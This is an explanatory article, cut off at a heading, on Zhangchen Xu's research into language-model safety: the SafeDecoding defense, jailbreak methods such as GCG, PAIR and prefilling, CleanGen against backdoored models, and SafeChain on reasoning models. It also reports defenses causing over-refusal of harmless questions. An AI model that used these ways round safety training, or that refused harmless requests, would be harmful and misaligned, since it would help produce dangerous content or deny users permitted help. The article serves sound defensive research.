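# Zhangchen Xu's work on SafeDecoding, language model safety and synthetic training data

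## Zhangchen Xu's career and the concepts his work uses

Zhangchen Xu is a computer scientist who studies the safety and training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. His best-known safety work is SafeDecoding (2024), which makes a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers by changing how software picks the first words of each answer. He also uses language models to write training data for other models, mainly with a method called Magpie. Earlier, he worked on systems in which many computers train one model together.

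### Career

Xu earned a joint bachelor's degree from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and the University of Glasgow in 2022. He mainly studied blockchains and distributed algorithms, which let separate computers reach a common result, under Lei Zhang. He then joined the Network Security Lab at the University of Washington, where Radha Poovendran advises his PhD. At the start of 2026, Xu described himself on his homepage as a fourth-year student, but by June he was on leave. He now writes there that he is building a startup "as the foundations of ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and hiring researchers and engineers.

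The homepage doesn't name the startup, but it is probably Bake AI. *AutoLab* (2026), by Xu, Huang and colleagues, lists Xu's affiliations as the University of Washington and Bake AI. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, Xu lists both Bake AI and BakeLab among his organizations. BakeLab's page there describes it as "Open Research from Bake AI" and lists him as a member. None of these pages calls him a founder of the company. ACTION, a research institute on AI and security, however, describes BakeLab as a research initiative at the University of Washington.

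Bake AI offers tools for finding out why AI agents fail. These agents are language models that take actions such as running commands or editing files. The company also offers data from human experts and simulated environments for training. It has announced Crust, an open-source tool that its publisher, BakeLens, says "intercepts and blocks dangerous agent behaviors before they happen". Xu pins Crust to the top of his GitHub profile, next to the code for SafeDecoding and Magpie. BakeLens lists no public members, so it is unclear how much he contributed to Crust.

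His recent research also covers agents. AutoLab is a set of 36 engineering and research tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or training a small model. Each starts from code that works but performs poorly, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Speed tasks use a logarithmic score. If the starting code takes 100 seconds and a human expert's version takes 10, an agent scores 0.5 for matching the expert and 1 for getting down to 1 second. Xu and colleagues tested 17 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. An agent's persistence in repeatedly measuring and editing predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt. Some models stopped after a little exploration, and others ran out of time without producing a valid solution.

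### Early work on federated learning

Federated learning lets many parties train one model without pooling their data. Several banks could train a shared fraud detector, for example, without showing each other their customers' records. In each round of training, a server sends the current shared model to every participant, or client. Each client trains it further on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's parameters. The server then combines these changes to update the shared model, usually giving more weight to clients with more data.

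An operator who wants to keep clients with better data may pay each client according to what it contributes. To score contributions, the operator can test each client's model on examples that the server holds, or build the shared model with and without a client's change and compare the two. Other methods measure how closely a client's change points in the same direction as the combined change from all clients, assuming that the most useful clients influence that direction most.

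Xu, Jia and colleagues showed in *ACE* (2024), a paper at the USENIX Security conference, that clients can fake these scores. Every client sees the shared model in every round, so a dishonest one can estimate where the model is heading and submit that estimate instead of an update learned from its own data. Because the submission resembles the group's combined work, the server credits the client for it. Faking an update also takes far less computation than honest training.

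Xu and colleagues tried the attack on five scoring methods and three sets of images, usually with ten clients, and gave the attacker's role to the client with the lowest honest score. In one experiment that client rose from last place to second, while the three simpler attacks used for comparison left it last. In further experiments with up to 50 clients, the attacker came first in 14 of 18 settings. The ranks exaggerate the gain in money, since second place in the first experiment meant a share of 0.108 of the total credit and an equal split among ten clients would give each 0.1.

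Checking the shared model's accuracy would not have exposed the attacker. In the main experiments, accuracy never ended more than 1.4 percentage points below its level without the attack, and it often ended higher because the attacker's poor data no longer entered the training. Six countermeasures also failed to stop the attack. The attacker does need to know which scoring method the server uses, but operators normally tell clients this for transparency.

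Brave, from the same year, protects federated learning without a server, where participants send their models directly to each other. A curious participant can infer private training data from another participant's model, and a malicious one can send out corrupted models, even different ones to different people. The usual protections against these attacks conflict, because the standard way to discard corrupted models requires inspecting all the models, which would compromise privacy.

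Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Brave*, get around this in four stages. Each participant first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its model without revealing it. Pairs of participants then disguise their models with the same secret number, so that others can compare them. If two hidden values are 3 and 5 and the shared secret is 40, an onlooker sees 43 and 45, and learns which is larger and by how much, but not either value. Next, for every parameter, the participants discard the few highest and lowest values, where saboteurs' numbers tend to lie. Finally, they add up the rest in disguised form and check the total against the commitments.

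The guarantee holds if $N > 3f + 2$, where $N$ is the number of participants and $f$ the number of saboteurs, so a group of ten can withstand two. Xu and colleagues tested that case. When the two saboteurs reversed the sign of every number in their models, accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell to 11% without Brave, about what guessing gives with ten digits. With Brave it was 97%, the same as without an attack. Every participant in these tests held a similar mix of images, which makes corrupted models easier to detect than they would be among, for example, hospitals with very different patients.

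In both papers, the attacker takes part in the training. Most of Xu's later safety work concerns attackers who can only type messages to a finished model. One exception is CleanGen, a defense he co-developed for models sabotaged during training.

### How a model produces its first word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

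$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

If someone asks a model, "How do I hot-wire a stranger's car?", the answer might begin with "Sure", "First" or "Sorry". The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for that first token in three situations.

| First token | Before safety training | After safety training | After safety training, with a jailbreak |
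|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| First | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sorry | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| You | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so before safety training the answer always begins with "Sure". Top-p decoding keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number $p$, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and draws a token at random according to them. With $p = 0.9$ the group in the first column is "Sure", "First" and "Sorry", and "Sorry" comes up one time in six (0.15 divided by 0.90). With $p = 0.7$ the group is only "Sure" and "First", so the same model never begins with "Sorry".

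The first token matters more than its length suggests, because each later token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(t_1 \mid \text{request}) \times P(t_2 \mid \text{request}, t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid \text{request}, t_1, t_2) \times \cdots$$

A language model is likely to follow "Sure" with instructions and "Sorry" with the rest of a refusal. SafeDecoding is a decoding-time defense, meaning a protection that works at this point by changing how software picks tokens without changing the model's parameters.

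### Safety training and the attacks on it

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the tokens in those examples more probable. The usual measure of error for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. If an example answer begins with "Sorry" and the model assigned that token a probability of 0.15, the error is 1.90, while a probability of 0.92 gives an error of 0.08. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses, which turns a base model into an assistant.

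Safety training teaches the assistant to refuse harmful requests. Developers may fine-tune it on such requests paired with refusals, or have people or other models compare pairs of answers and then train the assistant to give the preferred kind more often. The first two columns of the example table show the model before and after this training.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. It may wrap the request in a story, order the model to begin with "Sure", or add a string of odd characters found to work by computer search. ArtPrompt, an attack that Xu co-developed, takes the word that would reveal the request as harmful and hides it in a picture made of typed characters. Safety training covers only a sample of the ways to ask for something, and a wording far from that sample can push the probabilities back toward those in the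 table's first column. In the third column, "Sorry" is no longer the most likely first word but is still possible. Greedy decoding would always begin with "Sure", while top-p decoding with $p = 0.9$ would still begin with "Sorry" about 22% of the time.

Researchers measure the strength of a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attack inputs that get the response the attacker wants. The rate depends on who or what judges the responses. A simple test searches each response for phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot" and counts everything else as a success. If the attacker asked how to steal a car, the test would count "Sure, cars are fascinating machines" as a success, even though it doesn't answer the request. A second language model can grade the content instead, but it also makes mistakes, and rates from different judges are not comparable.

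A defense can reach an attack success rate of zero by making the model refuse everything, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, a model is over-refusing if it won't explain how to use a hot-wire cutter, an ordinary tool for shaping foam, because the question contains "hot-wire".

### Chat templates

A model receives its whole input as one continuous run of tokens, with no built-in sign of who wrote which part. A chat template supplies the signs. It is a fixed set of markers that the software around the model adds to every conversation, and a simple one has this form:

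| Position | What stands there | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens the user's turn | The software |
| 2 | The request | The user |
| 3 | A marker that closes the user's turn | The software |
| 4 | A marker that opens the model's turn | The software |
| 5 | The answer, from its first token on | The model |
| 6 | A marker that closes the model's turn | The model |

The model chooses between "Sure" and "Sorry" directly after position 4. The markers are ordinary tokens, and the model follows them only because its fine-tuning examples all had this form. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave markers out, change them, or write the first words of position 5 for the model.

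Two of Xu's projects start from this. ChatBug, a study of a weakness in safety-trained models, examines what happens to refusals when the input departs from the template. Magpie stops the input after position 1. A user's request normally follows that marker, so the model writes one.

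## How SafeDecoding works and how well it holds up

When a jailbreak succeeds, words that begin a refusal are often still among the model's likely first tokens. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the first-token probabilities of Vicuna, an open chatbot model from 2023, during an attack called GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of odd characters to a harmful request. "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" (as in "As an AI") still ranked near the top. A defense can therefore raise the probability of refusal tokens that already rank highly, without having to work out what the attacker wants.

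### The expert model

SafeDecoding identifies the tokens that lead to a refusal by comparing the model with an expert model, a copy fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and had the original model answer each one twice. GPT-4 checked the answers, and only explicit refusals went into the training set, so it holds at most 72 examples. Fine-tuning takes less than a minute because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

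The refusals used for fine-tuning come from the original model because fine-tuning on a public dataset can change the expert's first-token probabilities so much that its likely tokens no longer match the original model's. Combining the two models' probabilities could then produce ungrammatical or meaningless openings.

The expert is a poor assistant on its own. It was trained only on refusals, and it refuses many harmless requests too. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to varied tasks from 1 to 10, Vicuna scored 6.70 and its expert 3.46. The expert was also still vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get the target model to comply; 18% of these attacks succeeded. SafeDecoding uses the expert only to steer the start of each answer.

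### Combining the two models

For each token it protects, the software runs both models on the text so far and ranks each model's possible next tokens by probability. It takes the top $k$ tokens from each ranking and increases $k$ until the two lists share at least $c$ tokens. Xu and colleagues set $c = 5$. If the two top-five lists share only four tokens, for example, the software compares the top six. Only shared tokens remain as candidates, which excludes tokens that either model gives a low probability.

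Each candidate $x$ then gets a new value, where $p$ is its probability under the original model and $p'$ its probability under the expert:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the original model's probability, and with $\alpha = 1$ it gives the expert's. Xu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$, which goes past the expert by tripling the difference between the two models, so the formula becomes $3p' - 2p$.

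The table applies it to the jailbroken request about hot-wiring a car. All the numbers are invented.

| First token | Original model, $p$ | Expert model, $p'$ | New value, $3p' - 2p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| First | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| You | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| I | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

"Sure" drops from first place to last, and greedy decoding now begins the answer with "Sorry".

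Three of the new values are negative, so they can't be probabilities. This happens whenever the expert gives a token less than two thirds of its original probability. Xu and colleagues write that they normalize the values to add up to 1, but that doesn't specify how to handle the negative ones. Greedy decoding, which they used in their main tests, picks "Sorry" as long as the normalization keeps the values in the same order. With random sampling, if the software sets negative values to zero, "Sorry" comes up 90% of the time and "Sure" never does. If it uses softmax, the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities, "Sorry" comes up 48% of the time and "Sure" 10%.

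SafeDecoding repeats this for the second token, then the original model writes the rest alone. The developers of GCG had found that an attacker only needs to make a model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, so Xu and colleagues expected protecting the beginning to be enough. Stopping after $m = 2$ tokens also saves computation and limits the expert's influence on harmless answers.

The formula can turn the answer to a harmless request into a refusal, although Xu and coauthors argue that such requests are safe because both models will tend to answer them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone asks how to use a hot-wire cutter, and the original model gives "Here" a probability of 0.70 and "I" 0.02. The expert, which is more inclined to refuse, gives them 0.45 and 0.30. Either model alone would begin with "Here" under greedy decoding. But the formula gives "Here" $3 \times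 0.45 - 2 \times 0.70 = -0.05$ and "I" $3 \times 0.30 - 2 \times 0.02 = 0.86$. The answer therefore begins with "I", and if the expert also favors "cannot" as the second token, it becomes a refusal that neither model would have given.

In general, "Here" keeps its place over "I" only if

$$p'(\text{Here}) - p'(\text{I}) > \tfrac{2}{3}\,\bigl(p(\text{Here}) - p(\text{I})\bigr)$$

"Here" leads by 0.68 in the original model, so its lead in the expert model would have to be more than 0.45. In the example, that lead is only 0.15.

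### What Xu and colleagues found

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each, which are far weaker than current systems. They used six jailbreak methods and compared SafeDecoding with six other defenses. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna:

| Attack | Method | No defense | SafeDecoding | Best other defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
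| GCG | Adds a string of odd characters | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts by a genetic algorithm | 88% | 0% | 4% |
| PAIR | Has another model rewrite the request | 88% | 4% | 12% |
| DeepInception | Hides the request in fictional scenes | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| SAP30 | Uses a set of semi-automatically written prompts | 83% | 9% | 16% |
| Template | Uses jailbreak prompts collected online | 40% | 5% | 12% |

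A filter for unnatural text beat SafeDecoding against the GCG attack but did nothing against the other five. The best of the remaining defenses was Self-Examination, which asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. On Llama 2, a model with stronger safety training, Self-Examination flagged so many harmless answers that the MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31.

SafeDecoding had much smaller side effects. MT-Bench scores fell from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2, and the average time per token rose by 7% and 3%, respectively. Attacks on Llama 2 rarely worked even without a defense, so the Vicuna results are more informative. Varying the settings on Vicuna made little difference once $\alpha$ was at least 3, $m$ at least 2 and $c$ at least 7. Under top-p decoding, attacks succeeded somewhat more often as $p$ rose, because harmful tokens could be sampled again.

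The method did worst on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model that complies with most harmful requests even without a jailbreak. DeepInception succeeded 100% of the time with or without SafeDecoding, and plain harmful requests still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 90%. Xu and colleagues had to rewrite Dolphin's standing instructions to get refusals for training its expert. The original model had so little tendency to refuse that SafeDecoding may have had few refusal tokens to promote.

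In 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight, a model protected by SafeDecoding first refused and then complied, though Xu and colleagues call this rare. Their main measure searches for refusal phrases, so it counts a response as safe even if it apologizes and then gives the instructions. This particularly favors SafeDecoding, which works by producing such phrases.

They therefore had GPT-4 rate the harm of each response from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). On Vicuna, the average rating for DeepInception fell from 3.62 to 1.08, which is consistent with the low success rates. On Guanaco, another of the five models, only 2% of DeepInception attacks succeeded by the phrase count, but the average harm rating was still 2.54, down from 4.34.

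### Why the first tokens matter so much

Four months after SafeDecoding appeared, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that ordinary safety training also acts mostly on the start of an answer. They compared the token probabilities of base models and their safety-trained versions at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

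They then gave 330 harmful requests to the base model of Llama 2, which has no safety training, and it produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. Even a base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

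The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an extremely unlikely first token makes a whole harmful answer unlikely, even if the later tokens stay as probable as before. Training does little to change the probabilities of those later tokens, because the example refusals people write don't begin with partial bomb-making instructions, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces such a beginning for training to penalize.

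An attacker can exploit this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. Llama 2's chat model continued harmfully in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given 40. Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 256 artificial examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Afterward, prefilling succeeded in less than 5% of cases. The success rate of GCG on one set of requests fell from 66% to 19%, and general helpfulness declined only slightly.

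The opening tokens are also where further fine-tuning can undo safety training fastest. After six small updates on harmful examples, the chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. When Qi and colleagues kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning, the rate after a similar attack was only 4.6%. They note that SafeDecoding draws on a similar insight, since it also protects the early tokens.

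Better training can suppress unsafe content further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after a standard form of preference training. The staged method also improved resistance to prefilling.

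### Later tests of SafeDecoding

In the broadest outside comparison, *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 16 defenses on Vicuna with 50 harmful requests, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. SafeDecoding cut the average attack success rate from 61.2% to 31.3%, ranking tenth among the 16 defenses. The AutoDAN attack still succeeded 66% of the time and DeepInception 60%, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 0% for both.

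The different requests and judge may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues warn that the judge sometimes counts DeepInception responses as harmful when they only tell a made-up story or repeat the question. That could inflate the 60%, but it wouldn't obviously explain the result for AutoDAN. A classifier called Prompt Guard, which screens requests before they reach the model, stopped every attack in this test without increasing over-refusal. Two other defenses that beat SafeDecoding came from Zhang and colleagues' own group.

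Over-refusal is a clearer problem. Xu and colleagues measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests, which seldom resemble harmful ones. XSTest is a harder check because its harmless questions sound dangerous or touch on sensitive topics. Besides Zhang and colleagues, two groups ran SafeDecoding on it while testing their own rival methods: Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Defence Strategies*, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. The table gives the share of harmless questions refused.

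| Test | Model | Judge | No defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Refusal phrases | 4% | 64% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Refusal phrases | 12% | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Refusal phrases | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Language model | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Language model | 5.2% | 14.0% |

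How much SafeDecoding increases over-refusal depends heavily on how refusals are measured. The increase is about 8 or 9 percentage points when a language model judges the whole response, but between 39 and 60 points when measured by counting refusal phrases. This is probably because SafeDecoding often forces the response to open with an apology, and the original model then answers the question anyway. On a set of harmless questions that don't sound dangerous, Zeng and colleagues found far fewer refusals, with rates of 4% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama 3.

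None of these comparisons includes an attack designed to beat SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues expected such attacks and suggested choosing $\alpha$ and $m$ at random to make the defense less predictable, but they didn't test the idea. An attacker who knows that SafeDecoding protects only the first two tokens could, for instance, ask for an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions.

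Prefilling comes closest to testing this weakness, and SafeDecoding barely changes how often it succeeds. Wang and colleagues prefilled ten tokens of a harmful answer and found that the attack succeeded on Vicuna 68% of the time without a defense and 65% with SafeDecoding. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the rates were 33% and 34%. The expert model was trained only on answers that refuse from the first word, so it probably has little tendency to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

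Only some attackers can use prefilling. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can, but they could just as easily turn SafeDecoding off. The weakness matters more for online services that let customers write the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's Claude allowed this in 2024.

### Methods that build on it or replace it

Root Defence Strategies checks every token instead of the first two and needs no expert model. Zeng and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activations that 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries produce in a model. At each step, the classifier scores the model's most likely next tokens, and the method picks the least harmful one. In one example, an answer began "The best way of stealing a car is" and continued "not advisable".

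On Vicuna, this method reduced compliance with one set of harmful requests from 89% to 16%, compared with 21% for SafeDecoding. It refused none of the XSTest questions, and on Llama 3 it left the refusal rate at 12%. It generated 73 tokens per second on Vicuna, up from 42 without a defense, because a small added component predicts the activations, so the full model doesn't have to run for every candidate. Without that component, the speed fell to 21. SafeDecoding generated 32 tokens per second in the same test, a much larger slowdown than Xu and colleagues had measured. But on Llama 2, the new method lowered the quality of ordinary answers more than SafeDecoding did, and it can't produce a refusal if no refusal token is among the likely candidates.

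*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the chat template to check an answer partway through. Inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn produces internal activations that clearly separate harmful from harmless text, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. Activations at the answer's own tokens separate the two much less clearly. The model's tendency to refuse at the start of a turn therefore seems to be available later in the answer, if the software inserts the marker again.

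Wang and colleagues kept SafeDecoding's formula but replaced the full-sized expert with a much smaller model, fine-tuned on Qi and colleagues' examples of answers that break off and refuse. The small model also speeds up generation through speculative sampling, in which it drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once instead of writing them one by one.

The software tracks how often the combined model accepts the small model's drafts. On harmless requests, the small and large models usually agree, and the software chooses among tokens that both rank highly, or relies on the large model if the large model's top choices aren't among them. On a jailbreak, the small model tends to refuse while the large one complies. When agreement drops, the software considers the top tokens of either model, so it can choose a refusal even if the large model ranks it low. It keeps checking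 for agreement throughout the answer.

Attacks on Vicuna with ten prefilled tokens succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 65% under SafeDecoding. Llama 2's over-refusal rate, as judged by a language model, rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, and the time per token fell by 8% to 29%, depending on the model. *SafeSpec* (2026) also combines safety checks with speculative sampling, but puts the check inside the large model, which can accept a draft, regenerate it or sample several safer continuations.

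Using a small model only works if it shares the large model's vocabulary, and its weaker abilities can make the answers worse. On a set of school math problems, the larger Llama 2 model's score fell from 32.3 to 26.5 with the small model, compared with 31.5 under SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding also protected Vicuna slightly better against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception, possibly because the small model's conversational style differs from Vicuna's.

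## Backdoors, reasoning models, ASCII art and chat templates

Xu also helped develop CleanGen, which compares two models' token probabilities, as SafeDecoding does, but guards against a sabotaged model instead of a malicious user. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by slipping poisoned examples into its fine-tuning data. The model then responds as the attacker wants when a request contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and behaves normally otherwise. Companies often build products on downloaded models whose developers haven't published the training data, so the companies can't search it for poisoned examples.

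### How CleanGen works

When the trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's preferred tokens a very high probability. A model that never trained on the poisoned examples does not. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, therefore compare the main model with a weaker reference model and give each token a suspicion score:

$$s = \frac{P}{P_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $P$ is the token's probability under the main model and $P_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model. If the score is 20 or more, the software replaces the token with the reference model's choice.

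Suppose a backdoor makes a shopping assistant recommend a certain brand, and the main model gives the brand's name a probability of 0.90. If the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and the software replaces the name, but at 0.30 the score is only 3 and the name stays. Because no probability can exceed 1, the software never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 0.05. The main model, which is more capable, therefore still chooses most of the words.

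Checking every token separately would be slow, so the main model writes four tokens and the reference model scores them all in one run. If the third is suspicious, the software keeps the first two, replaces the third and discards the fourth. The main model then continues from the corrected text.

Larger batches need fewer checks but waste more work when a token fails. If $k$ is the number of tokens per batch and $q$ the chance of replacing any one of them, each batch takes $k+1$ model runs and yields $(1-(1-q)^k)/q$ tokens on average. Counting a run of either model as equally expensive, the time per token compared with no defense is

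$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

With the measured $q = 0.089$, this gives slowdowns of 2.00 times for single tokens, 1.43 for batches of four and 2.21 for batches of twenty. The actual slowdowns were somewhat smaller, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93 times.

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each:

| What the backdoor does | Success without defense | Success with CleanGen |
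|---|---|---|
| Slants the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
| Inserts a line into computer code | 45% | 0% |
| Promotes a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Produces harmful answers in longer conversations | 65% | 2% |
| Produces harmful answers to single requests | 77% | 3% |

The closest alternative was to remove some of the model's parameters and retrain it on clean data. That held attack success rates to 12% or less but cut MT-Bench scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points. CleanGen lowered them by at most 0.04 and replaced fewer than 5% of tokens when the request contained no trigger.

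CleanGen checks the whole answer, whereas SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens. Checking the whole answer matters because a backdoor can put a malicious line in the middle of an otherwise good program.

### When the reference model fails

CleanGen assumes that the reference model doesn't share the main model's backdoor. If it does, both models give the attacker's tokens a high probability and the score stays near 1. CleanGen can still work if the reference model has a different backdoor. In tests of such pairs, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Li and colleagues made their reference models by fine-tuning base models on 2,000 examples from public datasets, but two models fine-tuned on the same poisoned public dataset could easily share a backdoor.

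Newer attacks have mostly failed against CleanGen when this assumption holds. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the success rates of three attacks fell from between 90% and nearly 100% without a defense to zero when CleanGen used a clean reference model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model favor or disparage a topic. CleanGen brought the opinions in the backdoored models' responses closer to those in the original model's, but removing a planted positive bias sometimes left the responses more negative than they had been before the attack.

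CleanGen does worse when the attacker wants a plausible answer. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) tested it on classification tasks. CleanGen blocked every attack that made the model produce fixed text, but attacks that switched one label for another still succeeded about 70% of the time. In many of those cases, the reference model probably gave the wrong label a probability above 5%, which is too high for CleanGen to replace it. In the fixed-text tests, CleanGen also lowered accuracy on the three tasks by 9 to 28 percentage points, because some of the answers came from the reference model, which was trained for a different task.

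### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a reasoning trace before the final answer. The trace may contain dangerous instructions even if the answer is a refusal, and some services show it to the user. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates the safety of both the trace and the answer.

They first needed a judge that could handle such long responses. People labeled 272 responses from six reasoning models as safe or unsafe, and the researchers compared four automatic judges with these labels. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, matched the human labels 88% of the time. Searching for refusal phrases, the main measure in the SafeDecoding experiments, matched them only 70% of the time.

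None of the 12 reasoning models did well on both of the study's test sets: StrongReject, which contains plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which contains disguised ones. The full DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses to 85% of the first and 63% of the second. For the R1 family, from the smallest version to the full model, Jiang and colleagues judged trace and answer separately:

| Trace | Answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
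|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, 4% of safe traces led to an unsafe answer, compared with 61% of unsafe traces. Judging only the final answers would have missed the 22.4% of responses in which harmful material appeared only in the trace.

### ZeroThink, LessThink and MoreThink

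An unsafe trace might cause an unsafe answer, or the model might have complied anyway. To investigate, Jiang and colleagues changed the length of the trace without retraining the model. ZeroThink inserts an empty trace, so the model has to answer immediately. LessThink inserts a short one stating that the request needs little thought. MoreThink prolongs the reasoning by removing the end marker whenever the model is about to finish, and may add a word such as "Wait". It stops after ten interventions or 10,000 tokens.

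The table shows the share of safe responses from two smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1, with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Requests | Normal reasoning | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-7B | WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B | StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
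| R1-70B | WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

ZeroThink uses prefilling as a defense. Part of its safety gain is automatic, because a response without a reasoning trace can't contain an unsafe one. But across the R1 family, 36.5% of final answers to StrongReject were unsafe under normal reasoning, so ZeroThink must have made the answers safer too. MoreThink helped less and requires far more computation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning gives the model a chance to detect and correct a harmful plan.

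Skipping the reasoning trace loses much of the benefit of a reasoning model. *SAFEPATH* (2025) proposes starting the trace with a short sentence about safety and then letting the model reason freely. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a 32-billion-parameter R1 model scored 67% with this method and 53% with ZeroThink. ZeroThink was safer, with a harmfulness score of 3% compared with 12% for SAFEPATH.

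### The SafeChain training set

To make models safer without giving up reasoning, Jiang and colleagues built a training set whose examples include reasoning traces. They took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, both harmful and harmless, and had R1-70B answer each one five times. They kept a request only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they paired the same requests with safe GPT-3.5 answers that had no reasoning traces.

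| Model | Training data | Safe on StrongReject | Safe on WildJailbreak | MATH-500 (math) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None added | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| R1-7B | GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| R1-7B | SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 39.6% |
| R1-8B | None added | 46.6% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| R1-8B | GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 70.0% | 17.4% |
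| R1-8B | SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 83.2% | 40.5% |

SafeChain largely preserved reasoning, but it raised safety by only 12 to 17 percentage points and left more than a third of responses unsafe. These gains may be overstated, because Llama Guard both selected the training examples and scored the results.

SafeChain may also have preserved reasoning because of the models it was tested on. Both belong to the same R1 family as the model that wrote the traces, so the examples resembled their own reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training on SafeChain lowered the average reasoning scores of two small models from another family, Qwen3. One fell from 45.0% to 39.9% and the other from 64.9% to 60.9%.

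### Do the results hold for newer reasoning models?

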